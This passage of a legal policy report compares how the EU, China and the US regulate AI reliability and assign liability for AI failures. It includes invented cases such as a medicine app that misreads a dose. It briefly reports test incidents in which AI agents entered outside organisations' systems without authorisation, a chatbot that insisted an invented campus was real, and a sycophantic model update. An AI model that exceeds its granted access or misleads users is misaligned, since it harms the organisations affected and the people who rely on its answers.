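Both incidents happened during tests, so the Act might not apply to them. Article 2(8), reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. In April 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* described doubts about how far the Act applies during development.

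The plain wording supports lawyers who consider the tests exempt. Recital 25, available from artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms that the exclusion extends to product-oriented research and testing, so companies can rely on it as well as universities. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3, published by SpringLex (2024), also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. If an unreleased model is not legally a general-purpose AI model, Article 55 cannot apply to it. A practical argument for exemption is that safety tests are meant to provoke bad behaviour, and developers might run fewer of them if every unwelcome result could lead to a fine.

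The opposing reading relies on Article 55, which covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. Under Recital 110, such risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle. According to the European Commission, a provider also has to report a model still in development if it knows the model will be among the most advanced. At least one duty can therefore begin before release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

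The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3 defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Although the agents entered real organisations' systems, neither developer had planned a trial on those organisations, so the incidents may fall outside this definition. It is odd that the Act would cover a supervised trial but might not cover an accident with worse consequences.

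Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that any deployment ends the exclusion, including deployment inside the developer's own company. If so, a developer that lets an agent work on its real software would be subject to the Act even if no customer could buy the agent.

This argument is easier to make for systems than for models. Article 2(1), in the consolidated text of Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that put systems into service, but for models it mentions only placing them on the market. Recital 97 partly closes this gap by treating a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that maintains a product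 for paying customers might fall outside that exemption, but one used only in a test has probably not been put into service.

The dispute matters only for models that were unreleased at the time, because tests on a model already on the market are not exempt. For these unreleased models, the case for exemption is stronger, since Article 2(8) expressly mentions testing and limits the whole Act. But the exemption may only postpone the duty. A provider that later releases the model has to assess its systemic risks and could hardly leave out an intrusion during testing. The Commission could then examine what the provider had learned and changed. A model that is never released would remain outside the Act, even if it had done serious damage.

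A robustness duty for models would not have solved this problem. Article 2(8) would limit that duty as it limits Article 15, so the duty would normally begin only at release.

### When one company builds the model and the product

Under the EU's Digital Omnibus of July 2026, the AI Office is also the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both the model and the system. The same applies if they come from different providers within the same undertaking, so a company cannot change its supervisor by having a subsidiary build the system.

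National authorities remain responsible where sector-specific supervision is important, for example in medical devices and critical infrastructure. Further exceptions cover the administration of justice and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

| Company and product | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Model provider that sells its own chatbot | AI Office |
| Model provider's subsidiary that sells a recruitment tool | AI Office |
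| Independent vendor that sells a recruitment tool | National authority |
| Unrelated retailer that uses either recruitment tool | National authority |
| Model provider that sells a medical device | National authority |

The AI Office's powers over these systems resemble those of a competition authority. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices during an inspection. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a product, it has four months to announce whether it will act.

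These powers are of little use in the agent cases for now. The AI Office would supervise an agent that OpenAI built on its own model, because agents are AI systems, but the robustness requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Even once they do, they would not cover most agents, since an agent is high-risk only if it has a listed use or is a safety component of a regulated product.

From December 2027 the rule will matter more for ordinary reliability. Suppose a model update again lowers a recruitment tool's accuracy from 92% to 86%. If the model provider sells the tool itself, the AI Office can hold it responsible under Article 15 and examine both the tool and the model. If an independent vendor sells the tool, the national authority can require the vendor to fix it, even though the vendor would have less information about the cause than the model provider. The AI Office would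 supervise the model provider, but the provider would have no robustness duty.

### Faults below the threshold

Article 55 lets the Commission pursue severe accidental failures of the most capable models. It applies well to the agent incidents because even one case of unauthorised access to outside systems is serious, and because loss of control was already on the list of risks. A similar incident with a model that does not pose a systemic risk would be harder to pursue, because Article 55 would not apply.

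Everyday unreliability, such as the hypothetical decline in translation quality described earlier, usually falls outside this route, even for the largest models. The Commission could request information about such a decline if it suspected that the provider's documentation was misleading, but it could not order the provider to restore the earlier quality merely because customers needed it.

The investigations could still help ordinary customers indirectly. If the Commission required a provider to monitor its models more closely, the provider might also notice a faulty update sooner. But monitoring designed to catch an agent entering another company's network would not necessarily detect a misread date in a CV. Fortune reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies ranging from start-ups to OpenAI and DeepSeek. With a team of that size, the office will have to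 choose its cases, and it is likely to prioritise network break-ins over errors like the misread date.

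## The EU Product Liability Directive and who pays after a failure

People injured by a faulty model get no compensation from fines under the AI Act. They have to sue, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes it easier to sue companies that make software. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the original wording from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

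Older products remain under the previous directive, from 1985. A software update can bring one of them under the new rules if it amounts to a substantial modification, because the law then treats the result as a new product. This could happen if a company rebuilt its 2025 app around a different model in 2027 and made the app riskier in a way the company had not foreseen.

### Liability without fault

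Under the Directive, a manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, however careful the manufacturer was. Januschewsky (2026) writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that software developers will be liable in the same way as the maker of a kettle. The adopted text, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024), counts software as a product whether it runs on the user's device or on the provider's servers, and names AI systems as an example. A company cannot exclude or cap its liability to an injured person by contract.

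The Directive does not cover services, and the line between online software and a service is unsettled. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) suggests looking at who uses the software: who chooses it, decides when to run it, enters the data and checks the output. Under this test, a consumer who asks a chatbot for advice is using a product, while a hospital that runs diagnostic software on a patient's scan is providing a service. The patient can still sue the software's maker. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this.

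### An overdose caused by an inconsistent model

In this invented case, a company with twelve employees launches a medicine app in September 2028. Users photograph the label on a box of tablets, a general-purpose model run by another company reads it, and the app sets reminders. The app is a medical device in a high-risk class, so Article 15 of the AI Act applies to it.

Ana takes a drug for arthritis once a week. The app reads her label correctly in October, but when she photographs an identical label with a new phone in November, it tells her to take a tablet every day. She takes seven times the correct dose, spends three weeks in hospital and suffers permanent kidney damage. Her claim comes to €400,000. Nobody has told her that the model misreads such labels in 4 out of every 1,000 attempts.

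The app is a product by the European Law Institute's criteria, since Ana chose it, opened it and supplied the photograph. The company might argue that the app gave her only information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper. But the Institute distinguishes between software that displays what somebody else wrote and software that generates its own answer. The app generated the daily schedule, so the exception for information should not protect the company.

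### Whether the model is a component

The Directive defines a component as any tangible or intangible item integrated into a product or connected to it, including digital services that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The app cannot read a label without the model, so the model fits this definition well, even though it runs on another company's servers.

A component's maker is liable if the component was defective, made the whole product defective, and became part of it with the product manufacturer's consent. The app company consented by choosing the model. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* applies the same reasoning to a self-driving car that hits someone because of a faulty AI component, and concludes that the model's developer would be liable alongside the carmaker.

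It is somewhat unclear whether the Directive covers model providers, because it mentions providers of AI systems but not of models. A model provider could argue that trained parameters are only data, though this would be more plausible for a downloadable file than for a service that processes each photograph and returns an answer.

Under the broad definition, it would also matter little for liability whether a bug was in the model's parameters or the servers, since both are part of the service the app depends on. Most of the 2025 bugs in Anthropic's servers, for example, were outside the model in the strict sense.

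If both companies are liable, Ana can claim the full €400,000 from either of them, as the law firm Freshfields points out. If she sues the app company and it pays, it can try to recover some of the money from the model provider under national law, although a liability cap in their contract may leave it with most of the bill. The Directive expressly allows a small software supplier and its customer to agree that the customer will not seek to recover such costs from the supplier.

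The Directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. Someone harmed by a product that uses an open model might therefore be able to sue only the company that made the product.

### When an inconsistent answer is a defect

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than EU or national law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what Ana personally expected. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, and several of those that the Directive lists matter here:

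- **Reasonably foreseeable use.** This includes careless use, so the app company has to expect blurred photographs and users who do not compare the reminder with the label.
- **Learning after sale.** A manufacturer that designs a product to keep learning remains liable if the product learns something dangerous.
- **Control after sale.** If the manufacturer can still update the product, the court looks at its safety up to the moment when that control ends, not just at launch.
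- **Mandatory safety requirements.** These include rules on cybersecurity where they affect safety.
- **The users' needs.** People who take several medicines may be old, ill or confused.

A notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not free the app company from liability, because warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. However, releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

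An error rate of 0.4% may sound low, but if 50,000 people photograph a label for a weekly drug, about 200 of them will receive a daily reminder:

50,000 × 0.004 = 200

The company could reduce this number cheaply by reading each label several times and asking the user to check any disagreement. Legal opinion is divided on whether a court may weigh the cost of such a precaution against its benefit. The European Law Institute warns that some software errors are largely unavoidable and that the public cannot expect absolute safety. It leaves open whether people may expect an app that assesses skin lesions to be free of error. A court would probably still find the medicine app defective, because it gave a dangerous instruction that contradicted a clearly printed label.

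Ana would have more trouble showing that the model itself was defective. An error rate of 0.4% would be harmless in a model that translates menus, and the provider did not design the app. Her case would be stronger if the provider had advertised the model for reading prescriptions, since a court takes a product's presentation into account. Andrew Tettenborn, a law professor in Swansea, told MLex that it is "difficult enough to prove defectiveness for a normal product".

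### Getting the evidence

Ana has photographs of two identical labels and a screenshot of the daily reminder. If she tries to reproduce the error by photographing the label ten more times, she will probably fail:

chance of at least one error in 10 attempts = 1 − 0.996¹⁰ ≈ 4%

With 1,000 attempts the chance would be 98%, but only if the provider has not replaced the model in the meantime.

A claimant does not need to reproduce the error to get further evidence. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the defendant to compile new documents from its records and present them in an understandable form. It can also order the disclosure of trade secrets, but may restrict who sees them. This is a considerable change in some countries. Belgium's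 government has acknowledged that the requirement goes beyond its existing rules on producing documents, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national legislation.

The Directive's duty to disclose evidence applies to the parties to the case, while national law governs evidence held by third parties. Ana therefore has a good reason to sue both companies. The app company can produce the text it sent to the model and the answer it received, but only the model provider has the model's internal test results and a record of updates. She could ask for the relevant parts of the technical file that Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider to keep. The app company has no right under that article to see the file, so Ana might learn more about the model in court than the app company knew when it built its product.

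### When a court presumes a defect

Ana normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. In some circumstances the court must presume the defect, and the defendant then has to disprove it. The table shows how these rules would probably apply to her claim against each company.

| Reason to presume a defect | App company | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| It fails to disclose relevant evidence | Available | Available |
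| Its product breaches a mandatory safety requirement | Available if the app breaches Article 15 | No robustness requirement to breach |
| Its product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | Likely | Uncertain |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect is likely | Possible | Possible |

The Directive gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. If an app whose only job is to read labels turns "once a week" into "every day", that error is fairly close to an obvious malfunction. The model provider could argue that everyone knows language models occasionally give a wrong answer.

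The rule on excessive difficulty suits AI particularly well because the Directive mentions machine learning as a source of technical complexity. Ana would have to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she would not have to explain how the model works. She would then need to show only that a defect was likely. The companies' tests could help her do that, since a court must consider the evidence they disclosed before applying this rule.

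The court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if it has established the defect and the damage is typical of it. Kidney damage from an overdose is typical of a defect that multiplies the dose by seven, so Ana would not have to prove the causal link. The companies may still argue that taking the tablets was her own decision. The European Law Institute notes that national law governs many cases in which software prompts a person to do something harmful, so the result could vary between countries.

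### What a missing robustness duty costs a claimant

Under the Directive, the court must presume that the app was defective if Ana shows that it was less robust than Article 15 of the AI Act requires and the court accepts that the article protects against this kind of injury. She cannot establish a defect in the model this way, because the Act places no equivalent duty on the model's provider.

This is an inference from the two laws, not an established legal doctrine. The European Law Institute comes closest, writing that victims may find a defect easier to prove "should there be specific legal requirements regarding software safety", but it does not apply this to general-purpose models. Article 28b, which the European Parliament proposed in 2023 and later dropped, would have required models to be appropriately predictable and safe, and a claimant might have relied on that.

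Article 55 of the AI Act is a poor substitute, because a court might well decide that a rule about large-scale harm is not meant to prevent one person's overdose. The information duties in Article 53 do not require a model to be safe.

How much Ana loses depends mainly on how much the app company can pay. If it is well insured, it can pay the full €400,000 and she has little need to win against the model provider. If it has €50,000 and no insurance, she needs the other €350,000 from the model provider, against whom she lacks the presumption. Its absence also makes it harder for the app company to pass on the cost of a fault it did not create.

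Even a robustness duty for models would not guarantee that a claimant would win. "Appropriate" robustness is vague, and without a finished standard, a breach might be as hard to prove as a defect. Claimants cannot rely on Article 15 until the high-risk rules begin to apply, which for medical devices is August 2028. Until then, they would have to rely on other safety laws, such as the rules for medical devices.

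### The remaining defences

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. This defence is mostly unavailable for software, because manufacturers remain liable for defects caused by updates and connected services within their control. An app company could not blame an unannounced model update if it had agreed to use whatever version the provider supplied. A company can also be liable for failing to provide an update needed for safety.

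The model provider's best defence is that the fault lies in the app's design. A component's maker is not liable if the product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to instructions the product's manufacturer gave the component's maker. The provider would argue that no app should turn a single answer from a language model into a medical instruction without checking it. This argument is strong if the provider had published the error rate, but weaker if an update raised the rate from 1 in 100,000 to 4 in 1,000 and the provider said nothing.

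Either company could also claim that nobody could have discovered the defect, which is often called the development risk defence. It must prove that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time was not enough to reveal the problem, regardless of what the company itself knew. The defence would probably fail here, because researchers had documented inconsistent answers for years and repeated tests could have exposed an error rate of 0.4%. The bugs that Anthropic took weeks to trace in 2025 would also be unlikely to qualify, since they were difficult to find but could be found with existing knowledge.

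Member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it and that Hungary limits it for medicines. Germany retains it, except for genetically engineered products.

The Directive allows a reduction in compensation if the injured person was at fault, so the companies may try to pay less by blaming Ana, who had the correct instructions on the box. But the app exists for people who would rather not rely on the label, so a court might be reluctant to find her at fault.

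### Losses the Directive does not cover

Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The manufacturer must also pay for financial losses that result from such damage, such as lost wages. According to Januschewsky, the directive removes the old law's €500 deductible for property damage.

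The same model could cause very different losses in different products. These examples are also invented.

| What the faulty output causes | Compensation under the Directive |
|---|---|
| An overdose, followed by lost wages | Yes, including the wages |
| Damage to a laptop that its owner uses for work and at home | Yes |
| Loss of client files stored on that laptop | No, because the data are professional |
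| Damage to a self-employed baker's oven, used only for business | No |
| Loss of savings after bad investment advice | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| Rejection of a suitable job applicant | Normally no |

The Directive excludes pure economic loss, which means losing money without any injury or damage to property or data. It also states that discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves trigger liability. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring tool or refused a loan because of a wrong credit score therefore usually gets nothing under the Directive. An applicant who developed medically recognised depression might have a claim, but would have to show that the hiring tool was unsafe and that the rejection caused the illness. It is also doubtful that the tool would count as a product in a claim against the employer, which uses it for its own recruitment.

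The Directive leaves much of the harm from ordinary unreliability uncompensated. The AI Act classes recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk because a wrong decision can change someone's life, but the usual harm is a lost opportunity rather than a physical injury. A robustness duty for models would not change this, because the presumption of a defect does not help people whose losses the Directive does not cover.

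### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, might have helped some of these people. It covered claims based on fault, in which the victim has to show that somebody acted wrongly. According to the European Law Institute, it would have harmonised at least the disclosure of evidence and parts of the burden of proof. The Future of Life Institute (2023) wanted to go much further, with liability without fault for general-purpose AI systems and compensation for immaterial and systemic harm.

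Parliament and the Council did not agree on the proposal, and the Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). Claims outside the Product Liability Directive now depend mainly on contracts and on national fault-based law, which differs between countries. Other laws, such as anti-discrimination law, may also provide a remedy.

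A rejected applicant who sues for negligence must prove that a company was careless, that the carelessness caused the rejection, and that national law compensates the loss. The European Law Institute expects that a breach of the AI Act could support such a claim. From December 2027, an applicant might therefore cite the hiring tool vendor's breach of Article 15, but would have no equivalent robustness duty to cite against the model provider.

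The sums involved are also discouraging. Suppose a job pays €6,000 a year more than the applicant's current one, and one in ten people on the shortlist gets hired. Even if national law compensates for lost chances, the first year's loss would be

€6,000 × 1/10 = €600

Few people would hire a lawyer and a technical expert for that.

### National laws on the eve of the deadline

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. According to a Reed Smith count published less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve had draft legislation and seven had taken initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

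Germany has since transposed the Directive too. Its parliament, the Bundestag, scheduled the final vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The government published it on 27 October. At least four countries have now transposed the Directive. The number may be higher, because Slovakia and the Netherlands also expected to adopt their laws in the autumn.

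Austria had consulted on a draft by 12 November, but as of 4 December its government had not sent a bill to parliament, Januschewsky reported. The delay matters to claimants because a directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite it. A person injured by an app in Vienna may therefore have to argue about whether software is a product, while someone with the same injury in Munich can rely on a statute that treats it as one.

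## Accuracy, reliability and stable service as provider duties in China

China requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to take steps to improve its accuracy and reliability, a duty the EU AI Act does not impose on model providers. The requirement comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which China's internet regulator issued with six other authorities. The regulation took effect on 15 August 2023 and applies to models of any size.

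### Better answers and steady service

Article 4(5), in China Law Translate's unofficial English version, requires effective measures, suited to the type of service, to "increase the accuracy and reliability of generated content". A medical chatbot should therefore need more care than one that writes poems.

The duty concerns the provider's efforts rather than the result. The Chinese central government's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, published in April 2023, had required the content itself to be accurate, which no language model could guarantee. The final wording sets no minimum level of accuracy. A provider whose chatbot answers 60% of questions correctly might comply by taking sensible steps to improve it, while a provider whose chatbot answers 95% correctly might not comply if it did nothing.

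Article 13 requires providers to offer "safe, stable, and sustained services" so that people can use them normally. An outage of several days would be an obvious breach. The 2025 bugs in Anthropic's servers would be harder to classify, because Claude kept answering but sometimes answered badly. A programmer who received code full of syntax errors could argue that this was not normal use. A provider could reply that Article 13 covers access to the service and that only Article 4(5) covers the quality of the answers.

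### What the national standard tests

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, turns these duties into checks. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but it supports an official procedure under Article 17 of the Interim Measures. That article requires services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

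For the main test, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks and updates it at least once a month. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and check the model's answers by hand. They also use software to check the answers to at least 1,000 questions. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the listed risks.

This 90% mostly reflects content safety rather than accuracy, since 29 of the 31 risks concern illegal or otherwise harmful content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, breaches of copyright and invasions of privacy. The list includes "false and harmful information", but an ordinary mistake is not usually harmful in that sense, so a general chatbot could get every arithmetic problem wrong and still score 100%.

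The other two risks are gross factual errors and answers that do not help the user. They concern services with higher safety requirements, such as medical or financial information, and even there they may have little effect on the score. The bank needs only 20 questions on each, or 40 out of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them. If a medical chatbot got all 20 badly wrong and passed everything else, its score would be

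(1,000 − 20) / 1,000 = 98%

and it would pass comfortably.

| Check | What it concerns | Method | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Mostly prohibited or harmful content | At least 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | Prohibited content | At least 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
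| Questions the model should answer | Excessive refusal | At least 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Accuracy and reliability | Quality of answers | Review of documents | Policies and technical measures exist |
| Stability and continuity | Backups and recovery | Review of documents, backup files and logs | Backups exist and any abnormality was promptly fixed |

The test for excessive refusal comes closest to measuring everyday usefulness. It could detect whether a faulty update had made a chatbot refuse harmless questions about Chinese history or women's health, but it would not show whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

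An assessor reads the provider's documents to see whether it has adopted measures to improve accuracy and reliability. The standard uses "reliability" in an unusual sense. Providers must improve the format of answers and the share of useful content, but they do not have to show that the model gives the same answer twice or copes with misspelt questions. The standard therefore largely omits robustness in the sense of the AI Act.

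Providers must repeat their in-house safety assessment after every "important" update, a term the standard does not define. This rule is useful, but the repeat assessment has the same limits as the first. If an update made a model misread more dates in CVs, the provider could rerun the whole question bank without noticing. A sycophantic update like OpenAI's in April 2025 would be more likely to fail the assessment, because the listed risks include endangering someone's physical or mental health.

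The backup requirement could help after a bad release, because a provider that kept a copy of the old model can restore it. Assessors must also confirm that the provider recovered promptly from any abnormality. This is a check on results, but the standard does not specify whether a drop in answer quality counts as an abnormality.

CSET, which translated the text of the Standardization Administration of China, doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

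### The invented university campus

In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on what a provider owes a user misinformed by its chatbot. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, calls it China's first case on a provider's liability for hallucinations. The full judgment was not public when they wrote, so their account relies on the court's summary.

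In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated that the campus was real and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he pasted in admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot admitted its mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

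The court rejected the claim. It held that the promise did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and the company had not used the chatbot to make such an offer.

The court also held that the chatbot was a service, not a product, so China's strict liability for defective products did not apply. It gave four reasons, according to the reporters Song Duoyun and Wu Yong'an (2026). The chatbot had no specific purpose against which anyone could inspect its quality, and its answers were not usually highly dangerous. The provider could not sufficiently foresee or control those answers. Strict liability might also hold back the industry.

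The argument about control is only partly convincing. A provider cannot predict which campus its chatbot will invent, but it can ask the chatbot 10,000 questions about universities and count the invented campuses. Manufacturers likewise know their products' failure rate without knowing which item will fail. The first reason is stronger for a general chatbot than for a specialised one, because an app that only answers questions about university admissions has an obvious purpose to test it against.

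### Precautions that were enough

Since strict liability did not apply, Liang had to show that the company was at fault. The court divided the company's duty of care into three parts:

- **Prohibited content.** The provider must screen strictly for content that the law bans.
- **Warnings.** It must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, with a specific warning at the right moment when a question affects someone's safety or other important interests.
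- **Accuracy.** It must use the technical measures that are usual in the industry.

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explained that a provider is at fault whenever its chatbot produces banned content, but is at fault for an ordinary falsehood only if it failed to take reasonable care. The standard for falsehoods matches Article 4(5), which the court read as a duty to make an effort, not a guarantee of correct answers.

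The company had displayed warnings on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. It had also completed the official filing and security assessments. The court considered these precautions sufficient. But if the assessments resembled those in the national standard, they mostly concerned prohibited content and were weak evidence that the chatbot was accurate.

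Liang also failed to prove a loss. He said the false information had made him miss a chance to apply, but he had no evidence for this, and the court found that the chatbot had not materially influenced his decision.

The ruling still gives Article 4(5) some practical effect. CTILS reports that a provider must use industry-standard measures to bring its reliability up to the average market level. Suppose, for illustration, that most chatbots invent facts in 5% of their answers about universities. A provider whose chatbot does so in 20% of answers because it hasn't adopted a common technique could be at fault. But if every provider stays at 5%, none has much reason to fear a lawsuit, even if an affordable new method could cut the rate to 2%. The standard would become stricter only once competitors adopted that method.

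Services in fields such as health care, psychological counselling and emotional companionship must meet higher technical requirements. Liang's case did not test how much higher those requirements are, and the lawyers consider it an open question what precautions are needed to avoid serious harm to vulnerable users.

### Fault as the national rule

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published 24 provisions on AI disputes that apply a similar approach nationwide. A provider is liable only for fault unless a law specifically provides otherwise. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, explains that the provisions are guidance on existing law, not new law, but have considerable practical authority. Courts should consider the risks, the measures a company took and whether it could foresee and control the harm.

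Strict liability still applies to physical products. According to *规则转译* (2026), a law professor's commentary in Legal Daily, it covers self-driving cars, while generative AI mainly outputs information and does not directly injure anyone. That distinction would be hard to apply to the medicine app described earlier, because the information it provided was a dose.

Users can find it difficult to prove fault because the provider holds the test results. *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* (Zhu, 2026) proposes presuming fault when a company that handles personal information generates false information about someone, so the company would have to show it had been careful. This would help a person whom a chatbot falsely called a criminal, but not someone in Liang's position.

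People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) mentions a second hallucination case, in which an AI system made up a crime and a court held the provider liable. The outcomes may differ partly because a false accusation damages a person's reputation, which Chinese law protects directly, while Liang alleged only a financial loss.

### Penalties and exemptions

Regulators can act under the Interim Measures without a user having to prove a loss. Article 18 lets users report violations, and Article 21 refers to penalties in other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they must order it to suspend the service. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) notes that the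 final version dropped the fines in the earlier draft.

Breaching Article 4(5) thus has legal consequences, but the duty is vague. An authority could easily act against a provider that had taken no measures, but it would have more difficulty acting against one whose chatbot remained unreliable despite some measures, because neither the regulation nor the standard sets a maximum error rate.

Article 2 also limits the duty to services for the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, observe that this removed a worry for businesses that connect to a model to make their staff more efficient. A retail chain whose recruiters use a model to summarise CVs would therefore have no duty under the Measures to make those summaries reliable, although a mistake could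 prevent an applicant from being hired.

### Firms that build on another company's model

A firm that adds a chatbot to its public website is a provider with its own duties, even if another company trained the model.

The company that made the model may also be a provider. Under Article 22, providers include organisations that offer generative AI services through programmable interfaces, so a company that sells any developer access to its model probably has the same duties of accuracy and stability. This is less clear if the company supplies only one bank under a private contract, because it may not be serving the public.

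This can reverse the EU's division of responsibility between vendor and model provider. If a vendor sells a hiring tool only to employers but builds it on a model that anyone can access online, the model provider would probably have a duty in China to work on accuracy, while the vendor might argue that it does not serve the public.

The Measures contain no rule for dividing responsibility when both companies are providers. If a model update makes a public chatbot worse, the firm that runs the chatbot remains responsible to its users and has no express right to advance notice of the update. The Standardization Administration of China offers some help by requiring providers to disclose the service's limitations in their API documentation. The firm can also report the model's provider to the authorities, because Article 22 counts organisations that use a generative AI service to generate content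 as users.

A firm that downloads a free model may have nobody to hold liable if it fails. People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) reports that, under the Supreme People's Court's provisions, courts may exempt developers who share code modules free of charge and disclose their functions and safety risks. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University justified this on the grounds that such developers cannot control what others do with their work. The exemption is in the part of the provisions on intellectual property, so it is unclear whether it covers harm from an unreliable model.

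### Plans for a general AI law

China still had no comprehensive AI law in early November 2026. In July, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's economic planning agency, had promised to speed up work on one, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that another official of the agency, Wang Ruomeng, repeated the promise on 3 November and announced safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole AI lifecycle. Wang also mentioned separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI.

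China had already produced nearly 200 important AI standards by August, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), so the number of standards is not the main problem. The effect of new standards on reliability will depend on what officials mean by *ānquán*, a Chinese word that can mean "safety" or "security". Standards for the whole lifecycle could require providers to compare the error rates of old and new versions before each release, or they could extend the existing tests for prohibited content to more stages of development.

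## Disclosure rules, consumer protection and the courts in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive AI law and no general duty to make AI robust. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws mostly require developers to publish and report information about catastrophic risks. People harmed by everyday failures must rely on older laws against misleading claims or on lawsuits.

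### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*) defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would qualify, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

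A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but it chooses the methods itself. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified model, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

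The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required an independent audit every year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that removed both provisions and copied much of California's law (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), though some differences remain.

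| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
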